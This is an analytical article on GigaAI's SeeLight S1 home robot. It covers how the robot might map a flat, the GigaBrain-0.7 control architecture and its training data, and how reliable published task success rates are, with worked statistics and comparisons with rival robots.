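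To label an object such as a table, a neural network first marks the pixels that belong to it in the camera image. A depth measurement gives the distance to each of those pixels. The robot can combine these distances with the camera's position to calculate where the table stands in the flat. It then stores the table's name, position, size and the time it was last seen. Rooms can be named from their contents, so a room with a fridge and a hob is probably the kitchen. A family could add names that can't be inferred from images, such as "Grandma's room".

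### A table that moves by a metre

Suppose the S1 serves breakfast on Monday and stores the position of the dining table. That evening, the family moves the table one metre to make room for a guest's mattress. On Tuesday morning, the robot picks up a plate and heads for where the table stood on Monday.

The robot's sensor readings soon stop matching the map. Either the table has moved by a metre or the robot's estimate of its own position is off by a metre. The walls, the counter and the door frame still match the map to within a few centimetres, so the table must have moved. This would be harder to work out in a room so full of furniture that the sensors could detect very little wall.

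The robot shouldn't wait for that conclusion before avoiding a collision. If a table leg is now in its path, it has to stop or steer around the leg, whatever the object turns out to be.

Next, the software revises the map. A common method divides the floor into small squares and gives each one a probability of containing something. Suppose that on Monday the square under one table leg had a probability of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1, and on Tuesday the laser passes through it. Since any one reading might be wrong, the software lowers the odds gradually, perhaps multiplying them by 3/7 each time. After five such readings the probability is 41%, and after ten it is about 1%. The probabilities for the squares where the legs now stand rise gradually in the same way.

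The semantic map needs a separate correction. The camera detects a tabletop of the dining table's size and colour a metre from the stored position, and nothing at the old one. The software should move its existing entry for the table rather than add a second, or the robot might later try to lay places at two tables.

The robot can then make a new plan. On Monday it approached from the window side, but the gap there may now be too narrow for its base, in which case it has to go round. When it arrives, it should use its cameras to put the plate down, because a three-centimetre error on the map could leave the plate hanging over the edge of the table.

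A robot has to balance its stored map against what its cameras currently show. If it relies too heavily on an old map, it might release a plate over bare floor because the table has been moved. But if it updates the map too readily, it might delete the table whenever someone stands in front of it, then go looking for another.

A robot without a map could pass an easy version of this test by driving towards the table if it can see it from the counter. A map helps when the table is around a corner, or when the robot has to remember on the way back that the old route is blocked. A demonstration of the S1 coping with moved furniture would therefore be more convincing if someone moved the furniture out of the robot's sight.

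### What GigaAI has published about maps

Angen Ye and colleagues describe the control software in detail, but they don't describe a lasting map of a home or a way for the robot to locate itself in one. GigaBrain-0.7 has a short-term visual memory that combines a few recent camera frames with the current one, then discards the older material. This might help the robot remember a mug that its arm has just hidden, but not where the table stood yesterday.

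The model can still learn to roll towards something in view, because the standard format of its training data includes the speed of a robot's base as well as the positions of its arms. GigaAI has tested both this model and its predecessor on tasks that involve moving around. *GigaBrain-0* describes trials in which a robot moved boxes and laundry baskets, and Ye and colleagues ran GigaBrain-0.7 on EBench, a set of simulated tasks that includes mobile ones. A public demo, Hugging Face's *GigaBrain-0.7 · 3.5B vision-language-action model*, takes three camera views, an instruction and the current joint angles, and produces about 1.7 seconds of movement for two arms. Its listed inputs don't include a map, but its settings are for a robot with a fixed base, which would have little use for one.

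The earlier model, described in *GigaBrain-0*, uses depth as well as colour images, so it can learn that a cup is 60 centimetres away and in front of a bowl, which helps with reaching. But the depth information covers only the current view, and the robot loses it when it turns round unless other software stores it.

The S1 probably has such software. The China News Service reporter who visited the apartment in June wrote that the robot scans a new home to make a three-dimensional map. An unofficial specification page, chipsilicon's *Maker H01*, lists a 360-degree laser scanner in the base of GigaAI's similar-looking H01, along with nine cameras and ultrasonic sensors. Such a scanner would suit SLAM well. But the page labels its data "not verified" and gives the robot's weight as both 64 and 88 kilograms, so it is weak evidence even about the H01.

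The simplest explanation is that the S1 uses separate navigation software to get around the flat and GigaBrain to handle objects once it arrives. Many mobile robots divide the work this way, and it would explain why the GigaBrain-0.7 paper doesn't discuss maps. It would also mean that much of what Ye Yun claims about rearranged furniture depends on software the paper doesn't cover. GigaBrain can break "make breakfast" into smaller steps, but when one of those steps is to take the plate to the table, other software has to locate the table.

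## How does the robot turn a spoken request into movements?

The S1 reportedly runs on GigaBrain, GigaAI's series of robot-control models, but the reports don't give the version. Dou writes that GigaAI used GigaWorld and GigaBrain to launch both the S1 and the Maker H01. Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du only that the S1 runs on the company's own "embodied foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model for controlling a robot's body.

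GigaAI published GigaBrain-0.7 in August 2026, so the robots in the June demonstration probably ran an older model, unless the company was already using an early version. The newest published model at the time was GigaBrain-0.5M*, from February. BestHub's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling*, a second-hand summary of GigaAI's technology, lists GigaBrain-0 and 0.5M and then presents real homes as the next place to try them. GigaAI may have updated the S1s since. Ye and colleagues' GigaBrain-0.7 paper never mentions the S1, but it gives the fullest account of how GigaAI's robots work and reports tests of the model on the similar-looking H01.

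### From generated data to guided practice

In *GigaBrain-0*, the world model that makes extra training data by altering real recordings can also turn a first-person video of a human into a video of a robot. Software masks out the person's hands, calculates which joint angles would put a robot's gripper where the wrist was, and draws a mechanical arm into each frame. The generated data seems to help. After training on 50 recordings of white garments, the control model performed poorly on other colours, but adding a large share of recoloured copies to the training data raised its success rate above 80%.

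*GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to guide reinforcement learning. The model predicts what the cameras will see up to 48 time steps ahead, along with a score for how well the task is going. Each remaining time step subtracts one point and a failed attempt subtracts a large penalty, so a robot 200 steps from finishing should score about −200 and one 50 steps away about −50. When a green garment got in the way during laundry folding, the predicted score fell, then recovered once the arm had moved the garment aside.

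The control model receives the predicted future and a simple signal indicating whether an action turned out better than expected. A similar method from the American company Physical Intelligence supplies only the signal.

GigaBrain-0.7 uses a world model for both purposes and divides control of the robot among three neural networks, which Ye and colleagues call systems. A request passes through them out of numerical order, from System 2 to System 3 to System 1.

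| | Parameters | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 3 billion | Camera images, the request | A description of the scene, the next subtask |
| System 3 | 5 billion | Camera images, joint positions, the subtask | A predicted image, an estimate of progress |
| System 1 | 3 billion, plus 0.5 billion for movement | Camera images, recent frames, joint positions, the outputs of Systems 2 and 3 | A short run of movement |

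The systems have a total of 11.5 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. The model GigaAI released publicly on Hugging Face, *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base*, has 3.5 billion, the same as System 1 alone. Systems 1 and 2 start from the same language model and GigaAI trains them together, so they may be one network doing two jobs.

### Choosing the next step

GigaBrain takes instructions as written text, so other software on the S1 has to transcribe what a person says. It may also have to translate and tidy the request, because a mumbled remark in Chinese is very different from the instructions used in training. Ye and colleagues used a language model to rewrite those instructions in standard wording and to bring the Chinese ones into line with the English ones.

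Suppose a family asks the S1 to clear the table and load the dishwasher, and navigation software has already brought the robot to the table. System 2 is built on Google's PaliGemma 2, a network that can describe a picture and answer questions about it. Given the request and the current camera image, System 2 first writes a short description of the scene, such as "two plates, a glass and a vase of flowers", and then a single subtask, such as "pick up the plate on the left". Ye and colleagues give an example with a clothes hanger. Told to hang up an item, System 2 lists the hats and bags in view and produces the subtask "pick up the red hat".

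The request doesn't specify what to do with the vase. Most people know that flowers don't go in a dishwasher, and a network trained on a huge number of pictures with text has a fair chance of getting this right. A program with a fixed list of dishes would handle the vase correctly only if someone had included vases in its instructions.

System 2 produces one step at a time instead of writing out the whole job, so it can adjust easily. If someone takes the left plate away, the next image won't contain it and System 2 can choose another. But it may not look far enough ahead. For example, the robot might pick up a dirty plate before finding out that the dishwasher is full of clean dishes. Whether it checks the dishwasher first, as a person might, probably depends on how often the training recordings include that check.

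To train System 2, GigaAI needed recordings divided into labelled steps. For GigaBrain-0, software cut a recording whenever the gripper opened or closed. This works for picking up plates but not for wiping a table, because the gripper holds the cloth throughout. For GigaBrain-0.7, a model that interprets video finds the boundaries and describes each step, and people correct the doubtful cases. Some training examples include the subtask along with the request, so the robot's model only has to produce the movement. When an example contains only the request, the model has to work out the subtask first.

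### Predicting the result

System 3 takes the subtask "pick up the plate on the left", the camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and generates a short video of what should happen. GigaBrain keeps only the last frame, called the subgoal image. Here it might show the plate in the gripper, a few centimetres above the table. The image includes details that aren't in the subtask's wording, such as which edge of the plate the gripper holds and how far the arm is tilted.

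Ye and colleagues are inconsistent about how far ahead the video goes. Their description of the training matches it to one short run of movement, but they write in discussing their experiments that they extended the prediction further and that this improved success on complex tasks. The choice could determine whether the image shows the plate just leaving the table or already well clear of it.

System 3 also estimates progress towards completing the subtask, written V. GigaBrain compares the estimates at two moments during a run of movement and reduces the difference to a single signal, A:

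A = 1 if V(later) − V(earlier) > 0, otherwise A = 0

If estimated progress rises from 0.40 to 0.55 as the gripper closes on the plate, A is 1. If the plate slips and progress falls to 0.25, A is 0. A tiny gain counts the same as a large one, but A still separates useful movements from useless ones. Even a good recording may contain a fumble, and this signal lets System 1 learn the difference instead of imitating every movement equally.

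When the robot is working, GigaBrain sets A to 1, which prompts System 1 to produce the kind of movement that went with progress in the training data. GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang et al.) does the same.

Ye and colleagues say that GigaBrain-0.7 doesn't use System 3's predictions to score candidate movements or choose among them. A stays at 1 even when the plate falls, so it can't warn the robot of a failure. System 3 can detect such failures. In a test with a box, its estimate dropped sharply when the lid fell and rose again as the arm recovered the lid. But the paper describes no mechanism that uses such a drop to stop a robot while it's working, so recovery depends on how Systems 1 and 2 respond to the next camera images.

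GigaAI trains System 3 separately, freezes its parameters, and starts feeding its predictions to System 1 only during post-training on particular tasks. During this stage, GigaAI withholds the subgoal image half the time and, independently, the progress signal 15% of the time, so System 1 receives both in 42.5% of cases and neither in 7.5%.

This should allow System 1 to keep working without the predictions, for instance if a video model with 5 billion parameters is too slow for the robot's computer. GigaBrain-0.5M* has a fast mode that skips the world model. The predictions seem to help when there is time to generate them, since the H01's success rate at sorting cubes rose from 40% to 55% with both signals.

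### Producing the movement

System 1 turns all of this into joint commands, which it produces in short runs called action chunks. The 1.7 seconds of movement in Hugging Face's public demo are one chunk of 50 steps, with 14 numbers in each step.

The S1 would need more numbers than that because it also has a base to steer. GigaAI's standard format has places for the left arm, right arm, head, waist, and base or legs, and marks any parts the robot lacks. System 1 also receives a code for the type of robot it controls. The same network can therefore drive a pair of arms bolted to a table or a humanoid on wheels.

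One chunk might bring the gripper to the rim of the plate, and the next might close the gripper and lift the plate. After each chunk, the robot takes new camera images and System 1 produces another. Once the plate is up, System 2 can move on to a subtask such as "put the plate in the lower rack", and System 3 generates a new subgoal image with the plate standing between the prongs. This repeats until the table is clear.

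If the robot carried out every chunk to the end, it could go 1.7 seconds without reacting to anything new, such as a child reaching for the plate. It could react sooner by replacing each chunk before it ends, if System 1 is quick enough. In GigaAI's measurements, System 1 took about 0.22 seconds, but a robot's own computer may be slower. *GigaBrain-0* reports that a competing model with 3.2 billion parameters took 1.28 seconds on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer designed for robots. A small version of GigaAI's own model, with 402 million parameters, took 0.13 seconds on the same computer. The S1 might use a small version like this, a faster chip or a remote server.

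Within System 1, a separate network of 0.5 billion parameters called the action expert generates the movement. It uses the language model's intermediate results from every layer, not just the final output. When GigaAI tried giving it only the final layer's results, System 1 ran three times as fast but could no longer fold a shirt.

### Flow matching

The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in small steps. For each training example, the software takes a recorded movement a, generates random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them:

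m = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement. The action expert receives m, τ and the context c, which includes the camera images and the subtask. It has to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the recorded movement, which is a − ε. Training reduces the squared error, averaged over many recordings and many random values of ε and τ:

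L = ‖v(m, c, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

For example, if the recorded action for one joint at one step of the chunk is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the input at the midpoint, where τ is 0.5, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3. The target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. If the action expert predicts 0.7, the squared error is 0.09, and training pushes its next prediction closer to 1.0.

In a kitchen there is no recorded movement to aim for. The action expert starts from noise, predicts a velocity, moves the numbers a little in that direction, and repeats. Starting from −0.2 with a velocity of 1.0, four steps of 0.25 would give 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and finally 0.80. It does this for all the numbers in the chunk together, so that the elbow and the wrist move in a way that fits. (*GigaBrain-0* writes the target with the opposite sign, which would make it −1.0 here, but this only changes whether the software adds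 or subtracts.)

People do the same chore in different ways, and flow matching can learn more than one of them. If half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a glass and half around the right, some random starting points lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one. Predicting 0.8 directly would be simpler, but a network trained to minimize its squared error on the movement itself would learn the average of the two paths, which runs into the glass.

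### Short-term visual memory

One image may not show what stage a job has reached. If the gripper is open above a plate in the dishwasher rack, the robot may have just put the plate down or be about to pick it up. GigaBrain-0.7's short-term memory of recent frames can distinguish these cases. This memory adds little to the amount System 1 has to process because the software keeps only the blended result.

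Ye and colleagues compare matched models with and without the memory on a task in which similar scenes recur. Without the memory, the robot repeated the same actions in a loop. With it, the robot got out of the loop and went on to the next stage. This one example shows how the memory can help, but not how often. During training, GigaAI randomly removes the earlier frames so that the model doesn't rely on always having them.

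### Why movement training barely changes the language model

Training on movements can damage what a language model has already learned. PaliGemma 2 learned about colanders, cats and wine glasses from pictures and text, while robot recordings repeat a much narrower range of objects. If every error in an arm movement could freely alter the language model, it might get better at handling towels and worse at recognizing a colander.

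Training adjusts a network by following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce an error. GigaBrain-0.7 shrinks the gradient from the flow-matching error before it reaches the language model:

gradient for the language model = gradient of L(text) + α × gradient of L(movement)

The factor α lies between 0 and 1. If it were 0.1, the language model would receive a tenth of the gradient from a movement error, while the action expert would still receive all of it. Ye and colleagues call this soft knowledge insulation. Earlier work blocked the gradient to the language model completely, which protects the model but also keeps it from using errors in reaching for a plate to learn how to interpret a close-up from a wrist camera.

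The language model still gets some full-strength training on movement, because it also learns to predict movements as a series of symbols, much as it predicts the next word in a sentence. The text term in the formula includes these predictions. The robot doesn't use the symbols when carrying out tasks.

GigaAI also mixes about 272 million image-text samples into the training data. Some contain questions about where one object is in relation to another, or which part of an object a robot could grasp, press or pull. A model could learn from these that a dishwasher door opens by its handle, even if it has never controlled a robot arm in front of a dishwasher.

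### The training data

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 20,536 | 55% |
| Hand-held devices | 8,252 | 22% |
| Generated by a world model | 4,153 | 11% |
| First-person video of people | 2,862 | 8% |
| Simulation | 1,454 | 4% |
| Total | 37,257 | 100% |

The total amounts to more than four years of continuous activity. The real-robot portion is nearly 60 times the size of DROID, the dataset that took 50 people a year to collect, and contains 1.8 million recordings averaging 41 seconds each. That is long enough to put away a plate or two but not to clear up after a family dinner, so long jobs depend heavily on System 2 choosing the right sequence of short steps.

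These recordings come from 16 types of robot, but 44% of the frames come from GigaAI's own Maker H01 and 20% from its Maker M01. The S1 isn't listed, so GigaAI either used no recordings from it or counted it as an H01. If the S1 and H01 share a design, GigaBrain-0.7 was trained on more frames from that design than from any other.

People can record data without a robot by doing chores with a hand-held gripper fitted with cameras. Sensors record the position of the handle and how far the gripper opens. GigaAI recorded 6,876 of the 8,252 hours of this data itself. It then converted the paths to suit the H01's gripper, checked by calculation and in simulation that the robot's arm could follow them, and replayed a sample on a real robot. This check is needed because a twist that is easy for a human wrist may be impossible for an arm with different joints. The processing also makes another large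 part of the data specific to the H01.

First-person video is even easier to collect and shows a wider variety of objects and scenes. A model can learn from it where people grip a pan and what they do next. It probably learns less about how to hold the pan with a two-fingered gripper or how hard to squeeze. In a smaller experiment that began with 3,000 hours of robot data, adding either hand-held recordings or first-person video improved performance, and adding both worked best.

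The share of training data generated by a world model has fallen sharply. Wang and colleagues trained GigaBrain-0.5 on just over 10,000 hours of data, more than 6,000 of them generated. (Their introduction describes all 10,000 hours as real-world robot data, but their breakdown lists only about 4,000 real hours.) GigaBrain-0.7 uses fewer generated hours than its predecessor and about five times as many hours from real robots. Most of the growth in training data between these versions came from real robots and human activity, even though GigaAI presents itself as a world-model company.

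GigaAI deletes long stretches of training data in which a robot stands still. This saves computing time and focuses training on useful movement, but it could also leave the model with few examples of waiting, which a household robot should do when the microwave is running or someone is walking past with a hot drink.

### What "keeps learning" means

Ye Yun told China Daily that the S1 "keeps learning through daily use and becomes smarter over time", and Zhu said much the same to Shen and Du. The GigaBrain papers describe a process in which engineers collect the robots' experience, retrain the model and install the new version on the robots, rather than one in which each robot improves by itself.

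In Wang and colleagues' version, the robot works on its own until it has trouble, and then an expert takes over. The software records both parts and smooths out the jerk where control switches. GigaAI then retrains the world model and the control model on these recordings and has the robot try again. The robot's own attempts include mistakes that ordinary demonstrations leave out, such as a plate wedged at an angle in the rack.

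GigaBrain-0.7 does this in two stages. In the first, the robot attempts a task many times, and GigaAI retrains the model on the successes and failures. Each stretch of movement gets a weight that depends on its advantage, which is the reward it led to minus the reward the model predicted. If the model predicted a reward of 3, a stretch that led to 5 has an advantage of 2 and counts for more than one that led to 1.

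In the second stage, the improved model runs on the robot again, with a person ready to step in. If the plate catches on a prong, for example, the operator might tilt it and slide it into place. That correction becomes a training example for the situation the model couldn't handle. After retraining, the robot tries again, and the operator's corrections where it next gets stuck become the next set of examples.

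This can work very well, at least on a narrow task. Average success on four tasks rose from 30% to 100% over the two stages. The tasks were packing a gift box, fitting a bearing, attaching a link and fastening a cable tie, none of which is typical housework. Wang and colleagues included laundry folding in their tests of the earlier method. Ye and colleagues leave the details of how people intervene to a future report, so it is hard to tell how much human work each improvement took.

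The amount of human work matters more in a home than in a laboratory, where an engineer can stand beside the robot and take over when a plate sticks. To help the robot in a family's kitchen, GigaAI would have to send someone or let a remote operator look through its cameras and move its arms. GigaAI could instead rely on the robot's unaided attempts, but a person or a program would still have to judge which ones succeeded. System 3's progress estimates might provide some of those judgments, and the family could provide the rest by pressing a button.

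If the S1 works as the GigaBrain papers describe, it doesn't learn anything lasting between updates. Its parameters stay fixed while it works, and its visual memory covers only recent frames. It could put a bowl in the wrong cupboard on Monday, be corrected, and make the same mistake on Tuesday. GigaAI could fix this fairly easily with software that stores a correction such as "bowls go in the left cupboard" as text and adds it to later requests. The S1 may already have such software, but the papers don't describe it.

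The claim makes more sense if it refers to all the robots together. Gasgoo's *With 1 billion yuan invested* describes the cycle GigaAI wants to create, in which the control model runs the robots, the robots produce data, the data improves the world model, and the world model improves the control model. If 100 S1s each worked for two hours a day, they would record 6,000 hours in a month, about a sixth of GigaBrain-0.7's training set. Much of it would be uneventful repetition, but it would come from homes that people live in. This gives GigaAI a good reason to place robots with families before the robots are fully capable. Ye told China Daily that the company would use data from the trials, with users' consent, for "iterative upgrades", which fits this plan.

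Retraining a model on new tasks can make it worse at old ones, so an update may not improve the robot overall. An S1 that loads the dishwasher well might stack the bowls differently after an update based on other people's kitchens. GigaAI would have to test each new version on the chores its robots could already do, as well as on the ones the update was meant to fix.

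## How often does it succeed when tested?

GigaAI doesn't appear to have published a success rate for the SeeLight S1. The closest evidence comes from tests that Ye and colleagues published in August 2026, in which GigaAI ran GigaBrain-0.7 on the similar-looking Maker H01.

GigaAI ran these tests itself, typically with 10 to 20 trials of each task. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The researchers repeated many of the tasks on the PiPER, an inexpensive two-armed tabletop robot made by AgileX. The PiPER looks nothing like the S1, but its results help show how much a score depends on the hardware.

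### Chores without special training

GigaBrain-0.7 can do some housework after pretraining alone. Ye and colleagues gave the H01 three tasks with objects and arrangements like those in the model's training data: folding crumpled clothes, tidying a couch and disposing of trash. Its success rates ranged from 40% to 80% and averaged 58.3%.

The H01 did far worse on three unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) tasks: folding clothes, sorting items and heating food in a microwave. Its scores ranged from zero to 30% and averaged 13.3%. The PiPER's average also fell, from 63.3% on familiar tasks to 26.7% on unfamiliar ones.

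Some of this drop may come from harder tasks, because only clothes folding appears in both of the H01's task sets. Heating food takes more steps than dropping trash in a bin, since the robot must open a door, place a dish inside and press the right button. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, GigaAI would have to repeat the same chores with new objects in a new room.

The researchers also show the H01 picking out and moving grapes, which weren't in the training data for that robot, in a scene it had never encountered. This is impressive, but one successful run doesn't show how often the robot would succeed.

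The 13.3% average is the best public indication of how often the robot might succeed at a chore GigaAI hadn't specifically trained it to do. It is a rough indication because it comes from only three tasks and a few dozen trials at most.

### After training on each chore

GigaAI gets much better results by post-training the model on recordings of a particular task. The researchers compared it with an earlier GigaBrain model and several rivals, all post-trained on demonstrations from the same type of robot. The strongest rival was Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025).

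| Task on the Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | GigaBrain-0.1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up and washing dishes | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Storing household items | 91.7% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Preparing and heating food | 85% | 40% | 50% |
| Kneading play dough | 79.2% | 41.7% | 50% |
| Arranging tableware | 75.6% | 45.6% | 51.1% |
| Sweeping up rice | 45.8% | 25% | 25% |
| Sorting cubes | 41.7% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
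| Average | 74.1% | 43.2% | 45.2% |

Five of the seven tasks are housework, and the results on them are encouraging. The dish and food scores matter most for the S1, because GigaAI has shown it doing similar jobs. The 85% for food is far above 30%, the H01's best score in an out-of-distribution set that included microwave heating. The two food tasks may differ, but the gap suggests that the robot's skill depends heavily on practice at the specific chore.

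Sweeping is much less reliable. The robot has to keep a brush in contact with the table while the grains scatter, and it failed more than half the time. It also scored low on sorting cubes. Each cube is easy to pick up, but the robot has more chances to fail because it has to choose and place one after another.

The same model can perform very differently on different robots. GigaBrain-0.7 sorted cubes in 95% of trials on the PiPER but only 41.7% on the H01. In a test of following instructions, it picked up the spoon of the requested colour every time on the PiPER but only 56.3% of the time on the H01. Some of this difference may come from the training recordings rather than the hardware. Either way, the S1's scores could differ from the H01's.

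### Is GigaBrain really ahead of its rivals?

GigaBrain-0.7's lead over π0.5 on the H01 is too large and consistent to be luck. However, much of GigaBrain's pretraining data came from the H01, while the other models learned to control the robot only during post-training.

The comparison on the PiPER is fairer. On the five tasks that both robots attempted, GigaBrain-0.7 led π0.5 by about 22 percentage points on the H01 (66.8% to 45.2%) but only about 8 on the PiPER (84.9% to 76.6%). Two other recent models, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Galaxea's G0.5, averaged lower than π0.5 on both robots.

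π0.5 was also old by then. Physical Intelligence published it in April 2025, 16 months before the GigaBrain-0.7 paper. Ye and colleagues discuss the company's newer π0.7, which also uses generated images of the next goal, but don't test against it. They may not have had access to it. Their results therefore show that GigaBrain-0.7 beat a strong older model, and leave open whether it would beat the company's latest.

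Results in simulation are similar. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, GigaBrain-0.7 scored 66.8% under clean conditions, slightly below π0.5's 70.7%. When the software varied the simulated surroundings, π0.5 fell to 46.0%, while GigaBrain-0.7 scored 67.9%. That robustness would be valuable in a home. But on EBench, whose mobile tasks are closer to the S1's work, GigaBrain-0.7 completed only 33.3% of tasks, compared with 28.1% for π0.5. The researchers' main EBench comparison includes only publicly available models, so it omits Qwen-RobotManip, which appears on the full leaderboard.

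*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed specially trained robot models on many benchmarks without any training on the tasks. Ye and colleagues' comparisons include no system of this newer type. The review warns that such evaluations differ in how much task knowledge they supply and how many actions they allow, so it would be hard to rank GigaBrain against Astra from published scores.

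### How much can 20 trials show?

With so few trials, chance can move a score a long way. Suppose the 85% for preparing and heating food means 17 successes in 20 trials. A standard way to estimate the range of plausible underlying success rates is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the formula gives 0.794 ± 0.154, or about 64% to 95%. Across that range, the robot would spoil anywhere from about one meal in twenty to more than one in three.

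Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. If the H01 cleaned up the dishes in 10 out of 10 trials, the confidence interval for its success rate runs from 72% to 100%. With 20 out of 20, the interval would start at 84%, which still allows about one failure in six attempts.

These intervals account only for chance variation between repeats of the same test. A different kitchen, a heavier plate or a microwave that opens the other way could each lower the success rate by more than chance would.

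The percentages for sweeping rice are consistent with 24 trials per model. In that case, GigaBrain-0.7 would have succeeded 11 times (45.8%) and Xiaomi's model 10 times (41.7%), a difference of one trial.

Producing all five models' tableware scores on the H01 would take at least 90 trials per model, far more than GigaAI says it usually ran. The tableware scores on the PiPER fit 18 trials. GigaAI may have run 18 trials on the H01 too, with five pieces of tableware in each, and counted every piece separately. If so, 75.6% is the share of pieces the robot placed correctly, and the share of tables it laid completely would be lower.

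### Does predicting the result help?

To measure how much System 3's two signals contribute, Ye and colleagues tested the model with neither signal, with only the predicted image, with only the progress signal, and with both. The tasks were folding clothes on the PiPER, wrapping gifts on a variant called the PiPER-X, and sorting cubes on the H01.

| Task | Neither signal | Predicted image | Progress signal | Both |
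|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes folding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gift wrapping | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Cube sorting | 40% | 50% | 45% | 55% |

Gift wrapping provides the clearest evidence that System 3 helps. The success rate rose from zero to 80%, which would be very unlikely by chance, even in a small test. The success rate for folding clothes was already at its maximum, but the average time fell from 107 seconds to 75.

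The result for cube sorting, the only one of the three on the H01, is inconclusive. If GigaAI ran 20 trials of each version, the improvement from 40% to 55% is a difference of three successes. The full model scored 55% here but 41.7% on a task with the same name in the comparison with rivals. GigaAI may have set up the two tests differently, but chance alone could easily explain the gap.

The researchers also report a "task score", which gives credit for partial progress and can be much higher than the success rate. Without System 3, the robot scored 61.1% on gift wrapping even though it never finished the job. On cube sorting, the full model had a task score of 87.5% and a success rate of 55%.

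The difference between progress and completion matters when comparing robots from different developers. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, describe a wheeled humanoid from Carnegie Mellon University that costs under $15,000 to build. They report average task progress of 82.0% on three tasks and 78.7% on three others. These figures aren't directly comparable with the H01's 74.1% because they measure progress, not completion. A robot that completed four of five stages on every attempt would score 80% for progress without finishing a task.

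### Practice with human correction

GigaAI's highest scores come from reinforcement learning. The H01 succeeded at installing a bearing 20% of the time after ordinary post-training, 60% after it learned from earlier attempts, and 100% after it practiced with human correction.

The other three tasks ran on PiPER robots, and the model reached 100% success on all of them too. Its success rate rose from 20% to 40% and then 100% for installing a mechanical link, and from 0% to 40% and then 100% for threading and tightening a cable tie. For packing a gift box, it started at 80%.

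These results show that a robot that usually fails can become very reliable at a fixed, precise task. But none of the four tasks is typical housework. A bearing has the same shape every time and goes in the same place. A crumpled duvet would be a harder test of the method, because the operator's corrections for one arrangement of the cloth might not apply to the next.

### Seven jobs in a row

A family would want the S1 to do several things without supervision. Suppose that it has seven jobs to do one morning, that it succeeds at each 85% of the time, and that one failure doesn't affect the next job. The chance that it completes all seven is:

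0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32, or 32%

The uncertainty also grows across the seven jobs. If the true rate for each job were 64%, the bottom of the interval for 17 successes in 20, the robot would complete all seven 4% of the time. At 95%, the top of the interval, it would do so 70% of the time. A 20-trial test therefore can't show whether the robot would usually complete all seven jobs or almost never do so.

Retrying can make up for a lot of failures. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more attempt at that job, it fails only when both attempts fail:

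1 − 0.15² = 0.9775

0.9775⁷ ≈ 0.85, or 85%

One retry per job therefore raises the robot's chance of completing all seven of the morning's jobs from 32% to 85%, without any improvement in its basic skill. This assumes the robot detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, its success rate for each job rises to about 91%, and its chance of completing all seven is 53%.

Failures can be hard for a robot to detect. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes one whose software reports that it has grasped a cup when the cup is still on the shelf. The robot needs a separate check, such as another look through the wrist camera. It should also find out what went wrong, because repeating the same movement will probably fail again if the cup's handle blocked its view. In the review's example, the robot looks at the cup from another side and tries a different grip.

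One of the calculation's assumptions is too strong, because a second attempt often has the same problem as the first. A robot that can't recognize a glass door on the first try may not recognize it on the second. Some failures also rule out a retry, since a robot that drops the eggs may have none left to cook.

Ye and colleagues don't report how often GigaBrain-0.7 detects a failure or how often a second attempt succeeds. Those two rates would help a lot in judging whether the S1 could be left to work unsupervised.

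### What happens in unfamiliar homes

GigaAI's published tests don't measure how often a robot trained on a chore succeeds at it across many homes it has never entered. Figure tested this in September, and its robots succeeded 56% of the time across 30 rented homes.

| Test | Training for the specific chore | Surroundings | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaBrain-0.7 on H01, familiar tasks | None beyond pretraining | Like the training data | 58.3% |
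| GigaBrain-0.7 on H01, unfamiliar tasks | None beyond pretraining | Unlike the training data | 13.3% |
| GigaBrain-0.7 on H01, seven tasks | Yes | Not described as new homes | 74.1% |
| Figure's Helix 2.5, three chores | Yes | 30 new homes | 56% |

The chores and robots differ, so the rows aren't a ranking. Figure's robot might have scored well above 56% in a familiar laboratory, and the H01 well below 74.1% in 30 strangers' homes. Figure's result is still the most useful comparison for the S1, because the test resembles what GigaAI wants the S1 to do.

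It is also more precise. With 237 successes in 420 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is about 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the trials took place in only 30 homes, and one narrow bedroom could cause several failures.

Figure also used a new starting arrangement for each trial, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects hadn't appeared in the recordings of those chores, 华尔街见闻 reports. To pass the bed-making test, the robot had to bring the pillows and the corners of the quilt into the top third of the bed and leave it flat. 凤凰网 adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the evaluators didn't know which model was controlling the robot.

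According to 华尔街见闻, the model with the 9% success rate started from random settings and learned only from recordings of the three chores. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining on human behaviour is much better than no pretraining, but not that it's better than starting from a model trained on pictures and text, as GigaBrain does. Figure's previous model did start that way, so it is a more relevant comparison. 凤凰网 reports that Helix 2.5 matched the older model's success rate at a single location where the older model had trained, using half as much task-specific data.

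极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that peers think Figure's model can't generalize at all. That criticism seems too strong for new rooms, given the results in 30 homes, but it would be fair for any claim about new chores, which the trial didn't test. Salvador notes that the company itself cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved.

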